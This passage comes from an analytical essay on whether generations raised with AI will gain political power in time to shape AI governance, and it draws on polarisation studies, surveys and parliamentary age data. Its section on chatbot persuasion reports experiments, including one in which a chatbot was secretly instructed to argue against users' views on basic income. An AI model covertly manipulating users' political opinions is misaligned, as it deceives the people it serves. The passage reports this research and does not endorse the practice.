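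Both sets of findings can be right. Social media might make each user slightly more hostile, while cable television or the parties themselves might have made older people much more hostile. An experiment that pays people to change their habits for a few weeks measures the first effect but cannot show how much it contributed to a twenty-year trend.

Young people don't look very different from their elders in their hostility to the other party. In *affective partisanship and young people*, Levine found that young Democrats and young Republicans in the United States were equally likely to give the other party the lowest possible rating in 2020. Among Democrats, this share did not vary with age, but older Republicans were more hostile than younger ones. Studies that try to separate age, period and cohort effects on affective polarisation, which always requires extra assumptions, find that events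 matter most and that there is no clear cohort effect. They also suggest that people grow fonder of their own party as they age.

The Conversation's *Polarization may phase out of American politics* argues that American politics should calm down as millennials and Gen Z replace older generations, because they are less divided and less likely to call themselves strong partisans. But if attachment to a party grows with age, today's mild partisans may be strong ones at 60. In *Will young Americans become long-term Democrats?*, the sociologist Delia Baldassarri told Grossmann that the two younger generations already match their opinions to their party as closely as older people do.

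### How far chatbots can persuade

AI could widen these divisions if chatbots affirm everyone's existing opinions, or narrow them if chatbots present each side with the opposing case. Experiments show that chatbots can be very persuasive when people argue about politics with them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports on research in which people in Britain discussed a political issue with a language model that tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after. Conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a written message from the same model, a difference of 2.94 points on a 100-point scale. This implies total shifts of about 10 points for the conversation and 7 for the message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

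Chatbots can also move people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that people who talked to a persuasive AI about a real petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than those who chatted about a neutral topic. The versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not win the most signatures. Some people may have signed because the chatbot made signing seem easy or urgent, not because they cared more about the cause.

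Volunteers in these studies had agreed to a political conversation, which most chatbot users seldom start. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion without that agreement in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary version throughout, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

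| Treatment | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero. The main obstacle was lack of exposure, since 40% of the people assigned to hidden persuasion never saw basic income mentioned. This was true although the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and later added news stories and suggested questions about the economy to steer them toward the subject. But lack of exposure can't explain everything. Even if the whole effect came from the 60% who did see basic income mentioned, their average shift was only about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the shift from one open conversation.

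This is reassuring about secret manipulation on a subject that people rarely raise. It is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot for political advice, as about a fifth of American voters under 35 planned to do before the 2026 elections. Because they start the conversation themselves, the obstacle that Velez and colleagues found doesn't apply. A company would still have to instruct its chatbot to take a side, and journalists and regulators can notice open advocacy more easily than secret manipulation.

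### Chatbots that reduce hostility

Other researchers have used chatbots to make opponents like each other more. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies in which 3,960 American partisans talked to a chatbot playing a typical member of the other party. People were more willing to talk to the chatbot than to a human opponent. In the first study, participants chose between talking about immigration with an opponent for three minutes and thinking about their own death for a period of time. They found the talk as unpleasant as 9.65 minutes of thinking about death if the opponent was human, but 5.06 minutes if it was a chatbot.

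After talking with a chatbot about the environment for ten minutes, participants in the second study rated the other party 4.3 points warmer on the 100-point scale. Much of the improvement seems to have come from correcting mistaken beliefs. Democrats had assumed that Republicans opposed buying environmentally friendly products, when the average Republican mildly favoured it. The Republican the chatbot played was more extreme than real ones, but closer to the truth than the Democrats' guesses.

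The conversations had a modest effect on behaviour. In the fourth study, 67% of those who had talked to the chatbot chose a real conversation with an opponent over contemplating death again, compared with 61% of those who had discussed cats and dogs. In the fifth study, which included only Democrats, the effect on warmth fell from 0.46 standard deviations immediately afterwards to 0.05 a week later, too small to distinguish from chance.

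In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned each of 1,983 Americans to talk with a chatbot from their own party or the other one, which either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. Talking to a chatbot from the other party that agreed with them reduced affective polarisation by 11% compared with talking to one from their own party that agreed, mostly by making people warmer toward the other side.

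A chatbot from the participant's own party that disagreed with them also reduced affective polarisation by about 7%, but mainly because participants felt less warmly toward their own side. This is the second route described above, and it may help cooperation less. Participants found conversations that defied their expectations less satisfying, so they might not seek them out. After at least a month, neither effect on affective polarisation was detectable.

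Changes in policy opinions seem to last longer than goodwill toward the other party. More than a third of the British persuasion effect lasted a month, while most of the American goodwill disappeared within a week. The studies differ too much for a strict comparison, but people may remember an argument about taxes while each day's news gives them new reasons to dislike the other party. If so, people would have to use software that reduces hostility regularly, as they would Tang's better-designed platforms. All the participants were adults who had not grown up with chatbots, so the experiments don't show whether someone who has argued with chatbots since the age of six will be harder to persuade.

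### Support for international cooperation

Young people's opinion of the United Nations is the clearest sign that they are more internationally minded. In Pew Research Center's *United Nations seen favorably by many across 25 countries* (2025), a median of 61% of adults viewed the UN favourably. Adults under 35 were generally more favourable than those aged 50 and over, in both richer and poorer countries. In Brazil the figures were 68% and 44%, though older Brazilians were also less likely to answer.

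Pew has found the same pattern in earlier surveys. It could reflect a cohort effect or an age effect, but only a cohort effect would make support for the UN grow as older people die. Recent changes in opinion have been too fast for either effect to explain. In a single year, favourable views of the UN rose by 11 percentage points in Nigeria and 9 in Germany, and fell by 5 in Israel, where only 16% of adults viewed it favourably.

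In the United States, views of the UN differ far more by party than by age. Among Democrats, 74% of those under 50 viewed the UN favourably, compared with 80% of those aged 50 and over. Among Republicans, the figures were 42% and 32%. The gap between the parties was smaller among younger Americans, at 32 points compared with 48 among those aged 50 and over.

Young Americans are also much less keen than older Americans on their country taking an active part in world affairs. In Pew Research Center's *Younger Americans are less likely than others to support an active role*, 39% of adults under 30 said it was extremely or very important for the United States to do so, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over.

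An "active role" could mean negotiating a climate treaty or bombing another country, and the question covers both. Young people who came of age after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan may be thinking of military action. Deckman reports that only 29% of young men thought the United States was justified in striking Iran in 2026, compared with 40% of all American men. People can oppose wars and still favour cooperation, but cooperation needs governments that will pay for inspectors and keep their promises even when doing so hurts their own interests. People who consider world affairs unimportant are unlikely to demand that.

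Approving of the UN demands little of a respondent. A young Brazilian may approve of it but not feel like a citizen of the world, and even those who feel like world citizens may reject a ruling that costs Brazil money. A better survey for the fifth premise would describe a particular agreement, state what the respondent's country would have to give up, and ask whether the country should comply if the decision went against it. The case for the premise would be much stronger if younger people in most countries were more willing than older people to say yes.

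### Gen Z's view of AI in 33 markets

GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* suggests that Gen Z does not share one view of AI across countries, even though its members encountered the same few chatbots within a few years of one another. The research firm surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets in July and August 2025 and asked how serious a global problem they considered the dangers of AI. The table gives the percentage of Gen Z respondents in some of these markets who answered "very serious".

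| Market | Very serious (%) |
|---|---|
| India | 40 |
| United States | 40 |
| Indonesia | 39 |
| South Africa | 39 |
| United Kingdom | 30 |
| Nigeria | 28 |
| Germany | 24 |
| France | 18 |
| China | 13 |
| Italy | 13 |
| Japan | 12 |

The average market had about 970 respondents of all ages. If a quarter of them belonged to Gen Z, each percentage would have a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points, so the order of countries with similar percentages means little. The 27-point gap between the United States and China is far larger than the margin of error.

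Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys. In some countries people tend to avoid the strongest option, and "somewhat serious" doesn't count toward these figures. Online samples in India and South Africa also leave out many poorer people, who may know less about AI. Comparing each country's figure with the same people's answers about other global problems would help separate fear of AI from a habit of giving strong answers.

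The results don't follow wealth or region in any simple way. Young Americans answered like young Indians and Indonesians, while young Italians answered like young Chinese and Japanese. Low concern also doesn't imply enthusiasm. In the Melbourne study, Japan had some of the lowest trust in AI of the 47 countries, so a young person there may consider AI unreliable without seeing it as a grave danger to the world.

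Members of Tapscott's "first global generation" would need to feel they belong together as well as hold similar opinions. Even within one country, that feeling is not unique to the young. In an American poll that KION reported, most people of every age felt they had a lot in common with their generation, but those aged 65 and over were 10 percentage points more likely than those under 35 to consider their generation politically relevant to them.

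Different levels of fear need not prevent an agreement about AI. Countries often sign the same treaty for different reasons, and a government that worries little about AI might accept limits in return for trade or access to computer chips. That would be ordinary bargaining between states, whereas the strong claim is that young people will find common ground across borders because they share an outlook. Yet young people in the two countries with the most advanced AI disagree widely about whether there is a serious problem to solve.

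## When younger cohorts will hold power

Even if a generation agreed about AI, it would need to gain power while the important decisions were still open, which is the sixth premise of the strong claim. Under the strictest definition of AI natives, the oldest cannot sit in the US House of Representatives until the early 2040s. If they follow today's career patterns, about half of those who win a seat will first do so after 2067. They can vote, sue, protest and start companies sooner. International bodies already consult young people about AI, but it is hard to find a rule that changed as a result.

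### How fast replacement changes opinion

A short formula separates the effect of generational replacement from the effect of people changing their minds. Suppose that newcomers replace a share r of the population over some period. If about as many people enter as leave, then

change in average = r × (N − L) + (1 − r) × S

where N is the newcomers' average at the end of the period, L is the leavers' average at the start, and S is the change among people who were there throughout.

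About 3.09 million people died in the United States in 2025 (Tsai, *Provisional Data*, 2026), equal to about 1.1% of the 269.8 million adults in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Estimates of the Total Resident Population* (2026). The bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025) reports 73.1 million children, so roughly 4.1 million people turn 18 each year, or 1.5% of the adult population. At the higher of these two rates, 7.5% of adults would be replaced by new adults within five years.

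If the newcomers are 20 percentage points more likely to support a policy than the people they replace, and everyone else keeps the same opinion, support rises by 0.075 × 20 = 1.5 points in five years and by about 6 points in twenty.

Opinion on AI has moved ten times as fast. McClain and Park found that the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. Even if every newcomer had been concerned and nobody who died had been, replacement would have added only 7.5 of those 15 points. More realistically, if the newcomers answered like other people under 30 in 2026 (55%) and those who died had answered like people aged 65 and over in 2021 (43%), replacement accounts for about 1 point, and people who were adults throughout account for the other 14.

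Cohort replacement matters more over decades because its effects add up steadily, while the effects of people changing their minds can cancel out. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) separated these two effects on American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both had moved opinion away from traditional views, but replacement did so steadily, while the effect of people changing their minds varied erratically from survey to survey. According to research cited in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* (2024), most changes in American opinion come mainly from replacement. Opinion shifts fastest when both effects move it in the same direction, as they did on gay rights, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*.

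Whether generational replacement will become the main source of change in opinion on AI depends on how firmly people hold their views. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) contrasts two models. In one, each person has a settled opinion that events disturb only temporarily. In the other, people make lasting changes to their opinions when they learn something new. If the first model is right about AI, today's worry could fade and upbringing could eventually matter a great deal. But with 1.5% of adults new each year, AI natives would not make up half of American adults until the late 2060s.

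### How old the people in power are

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, collects data on their members' ages. Joshi (2026), in *Youth participation in national parliaments*, reports that in 210 chambers, only 2.8% of members were 30 or under when their current term began, and another 16% were aged 31 to 40. By comparison, people aged 18 to 30 make up nearly a fifth of the world's population.

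The share of members of parliament aged 30 or under has grown by three-quarters since 2014, when it was 1.6%. But it did not rise between 2023 and 2025, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Youth representation in parliament flatlines for first time in 12 years* (2026). This was the first stall since the IPU began counting. The IPU's young members want the share to reach 15% by 2035, but at the average pace since 2014, that would take more than a century. Their other target, for 35% of members of parliament to be 40 or under, would take about 30 years.

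National leaders are older still. Pew Research Center's *As Trump turns 80* (2026) puts the median age of leaders in 186 countries at 63. The youngest, Nepal's Balendra Shah, was 36 and had come to power after youth-led protests there.

When the current U.S. Congress began, the median age was 57.5 in the House and 64.7 in the Senate, according to Pew Research Center's *Age and generation in the 119th Congress* (2025). The median age of all Americans was 39.1 in 2024, according to 401(k) Specialist's *U.S. Median Age Hits New Record High While Under-18 Population Falls*, though the median age of adults was about 48.

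Even a large turnover changes these ages slowly. Green and Hunter (2026), in *Congress gets a historic overhaul from every direction*, counted 102 new House members and 21 new senators after the November elections, the largest group of new senators since 1946. Yet the average senator will be less than a year younger than at the start of the current Congress, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *The Senate’s Average Age Barely Budges* (2026). The change is small because the 79 remaining senators have each aged two years, which adds 0.79 × 2 = 1.6 years to the average. To offset that, the newcomers must be about seven and a half years younger than their predecessors were two years earlier.

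New members of Congress are not always young. *How one freshman photo defines the new Congress* (McFall, 2026) describes five newcomers posing together at the Capitol, including Melat Kiros, a 29-year-old socialist from Colorado, and Paul LePage, a 78-year-old former governor of Maine.

### Why people reach office late

Minimum ages are the simplest reason legislatures have few young members. In 69.7% of the chambers that Joshi studied, people can vote before they are old enough to become members. The US Constitution sets the minimum at 25 for the House and 30 for the Senate. But these limits can't explain why the median new House member in 2025 was 50.

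Party careers explain more of the delay before younger cohorts hold power. *Gen Z and millennials are running for Congress in record numbers* (Contreras, 2026) reports that only 21.2% of Gen Z candidates were still in the race by early September 2026, compared with 44.5% of baby boomers. The figures come from Future Caucus' *On the Rise 2026* (2026), which found ages for 2,758 candidates, 4% of them from Gen Z. That leaves about 23 Gen Z candidates nationwide. Part of the gap arises because sitting members, who average 59, usually win renomination.

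Many young candidates also lacked the experience, money and party support that help people advance. Nearly a third of Gen Z candidates failed to qualify for a primary ballot, compared with 9.4% of Generation X candidates. Only 1.7% of Gen Z candidates had served in a state legislature. Among challengers, nearly 40% of those with that experience reached the general election, compared with 26.2% of those without it. State legislators may be better campaigners to begin with, but anyone who serves in a legislature first spends several years there.

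Voters also help keep older politicians in office. In a CNN poll reported in Roll Call's *Congress’ wide age gap comes into focus* (2026), nearly six in ten Americans called it a major problem that a quarter of Congress was over 70. But James Curry, a political scientist at Notre Dame, told Roll Call that the same voters tend to re-elect older members when they run. Young people's low turnout gives parties less reason to change this. Before the 2026 elections, only a third of Americans under 30 told Harvard's pollsters they would definitely vote.

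Electoral rules can bring younger people into legislatures. Joshi reports that countries where each district elects several members in proportion to votes tend to have more young members than countries with single-member districts. In Ecuador, a 2022 law required a quarter of candidates to be young, and the share of members aged 30 or under rose from 5.1% to 13.9%.

The evidence that term limits bring in younger legislators is weaker than it first appears. In eight chambers with term limits, 29.7% of members are 40 or under, which Joshi compares with a world average of 19.0%. That average includes upper chambers, where young members are rare, but none of the eight is an upper chamber. The average for comparable chambers is 21.4%, which reduces the difference from 10.7 percentage points to 8.3. Six of the eight are also in Latin America, where legislatures have many young members anyway.

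Many young members who win a seat don't keep it after the next election. In 38 chambers, about 51% of members aged 40 or under stayed on after the latest election, compared with about 75% of members of all ages. The 75% figure may be slightly too high because it can include people who returned after a break. Some young members lose and others choose to leave, but either way they go before they can build up much influence.

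Political upheaval can bypass all these obstacles. After Armenia's Velvet Revolution in 2018, voters turned to politicians with no ties to the old government, and 56.1% of the parliament is now 40 or under. Turkmenistan has nearly the same share, 54.8%, but it is a dictatorship whose parliament has little power, so a young parliament doesn't always mean that young people govern.

The young people who reach office may also differ from the rest of their cohort. Women make up 17.1% of Gen Z candidates for Congress, compared with 30.7% of Generation X candidates. Since young American women and men vote differently, a Gen Z caucus made up mostly of men could misrepresent its generation. The pattern is reversed worldwide, where women make up 42.8% of the youngest members of parliament but 27.2% of all members.

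### A timetable for AI natives

The table follows someone born in 2017, who is among the oldest AI natives under the strict definition. The medians are from 2025 and 2026 and may change.

| Stage | Age | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Voting in US elections | 18 | 2035 |
| Minimum age for the House | 25 | 2042 |
| Minimum age for the Senate | 30 | 2047 |
| Minimum age for the presidency | 35 | 2052 |
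| Median new House member | 50 | 2067 |
| Median House member | 58 | 2075 |
| Median national leader | 63 | 2080 |
| Median senator | 65 | 2082 |

Gourley's timetable in OODA Loop has AI natives reaching Congress in 2045 and the presidency in 2053. They could legally enter Congress earlier, since a candidate born in 2017 could win a House seat in November 2042. Some other countries would admit them sooner still. Ecuador's parliament has a 19-year-old member, so an AI native could sit there by about 2036.

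Forecasts of when AI will match the best human experts in every field differ by decades. If it happens by 2030, as shorter forecasts predict, the oldest AI natives will be 12 or 13. If it takes until 2040, they will be 22 or 23, old enough to vote but too young to serve in the House. If it takes until 2060, they will be in their early forties, still younger than most people are when they first enter Congress. AI natives would hold many senior offices before AI reaches that level only if it develops much more slowly than these forecasts suggest.

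By then, governments and companies may have settled who can train powerful systems, who is liable for the damage those systems do, and which international body, if any, inspects them. Early rules can last a very long time. For example, the minimum ages for members of Congress, which will keep AI natives out until the 2040s, date from 1787.

Legislators can amend most rules, and rules about a fast-changing technology tend to need amending. AI natives who entered parliaments in the 2040s might find laws from the 2020s as poorly suited to the AI of their time as telephone regulations are to the internet. They would then have a real part in governing AI, though they would be revising a system that older people designed. The power to amend laws would not help if something irreversible had already happened, such as a government using AI to make itself impossible to remove.

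Britton counts Gen Z as AI natives, which brings the timetable forward by about twenty years. Gen Z's oldest members can already sit in the House and will be old enough for the presidency in 2032. But they were as old as 25 when ChatGPT appeared, so they are less likely to have an outlook formed by growing up with AI. This broader definition therefore satisfies the sixth premise but makes the first harder to defend.

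### Influence before office

Young people can affect how societies use AI without sitting in parliament, for example by starting a company. Mark Zuckerberg was 19 when he launched Facebook, an age the oldest AI natives will reach in 2036. But training a leading AI model costs far more than building a website did in 2004, so a young founder would depend on investors who are probably much older. Staff in their twenties at an existing AI company can shape a product that hundreds of millions of people use, but their employers can overrule them. On Gourley's timetable, AI natives will start such jobs in about 2039, and by then companies may use AI for much of the work that junior staff do now.

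People too young to vote can still go to court. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 plaintiffs who were 18 or under when they sued won a ruling in 2023 that the state had violated their right to a healthy environment by ignoring climate effects when it approved fossil-fuel projects. Similar plaintiffs could ask a court to stop a school or welfare agency from using AI in ways that break existing law, though courts can't negotiate treaties.

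Protest has no minimum age either, and the protests in Nepal brought down a government within two days. In the United States, some of this protest is directed at AI. Kiros spoke at a protest against AI data centres in Denver two weeks before winning her seat. If more people like her enter Congress, Gen Z's first effect on AI policy may be to restrict the technology, which is not the use of power that Tang or Altman describes.

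International bodies involve young people mostly by consulting them. On 12 August 2026, more than 600 young people met at UN headquarters in New York and presented a Youth-led Declaration on AI Policy and Governance. The United Nations (2026) said the declaration would "inform" its future work on governing AI, especially the Global Digital Compact. Governments adopted that agreement in 2024, so the declaration can influence only how they carry it out or revise it. Felipe Paullier, the UN's assistant secretary-general for youth affairs, warned at the meeting against consulting young people "in a tokenistic way at the end of a process".

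Other accounts also describe young people as outsiders. A month earlier, as governments discussed AI in Geneva, Gabriel (2026) complained in *If AI is shaping children's futures* that children were still largely absent from such decisions. Gabriel, who works for the charity World Vision, lists what children in several countries have asked for, including privacy, laws that governments enforce, and companies that are held accountable for harm. Many adults want the same things, so consulting children may add urgency and useful detail without changing the resulting policy.

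During the 2025 World Economic Forum, young people in Davos held a mock negotiation on regulating language models. In *From Davos to Global Governance*, published in the Yale Review of International Studies, one participant proposed giving young people power they did not yet have, through seats in international AI talks and a global youth assembly.

None of the three accounts describes a rule that governments changed because young people asked. Such influence is hard to detect, since a diplomat may take an idea from a youth meeting without crediting it. Researchers could look for it by comparing drafts of an agreement from before and after a consultation, and checking whether new clauses match the young people's proposals more closely than other groups' proposals. Consultation is more likely to matter when officials have to respond. In Taiwan, a ministry had to respond to the 16-year-old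 who petitioned against disposable tableware, but governments have no duty to respond to the New York declaration.

### Whether office changes newcomers

Young people who win power may come to behave like the people they replaced. Edward Markey and Ron Wyden, now among the oldest members of Congress, entered the House at 30 and 31. Charles Grassley, now the oldest member at 92 or 93, entered at 41.

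Long service in Congress also brings committee chairs and party leadership, so members keep running to gain power, Curry told Roll Call. An AI native who entered the House at 25 and waited twenty years to chair a committee would become chair in about 2063, after spending most of their adult life among other politicians. People who dislike the system may leave early, so its leaders may be those who suited it from the start.

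Age affects what legislators work on. Curry found that older members of Congress spend more time on less prominent issues that matter to older people, regardless of their district. Younger members tend to focus on issues such as childcare, often because they have small children. Joshi interviewed 64 current and former young members of parliament and found similar concerns, including housing, climate change, mental health and disinformation. Much of this looks like an age effect rather than a generational one, since a member who campaigns for cheaper childcare at 35 may well campaign for better pensions at 70.

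Opinions about how countries should deal with one another might last longer, because they depend less on a person's stage of life. Andrea Menicucci, a 21-year-old member of San Marino's parliament, told Joshi that he wanted "to restore the spirit of cooperation" in settling international disputes. But older politicians often say the same, and San Marino, with about 34,000 people, has little choice but to cooperate with its neighbours. Better evidence would come from following legislators like him for decades to see whether, compared with earlier generations at the same age, they more often accept international rulings that cost their voters money.
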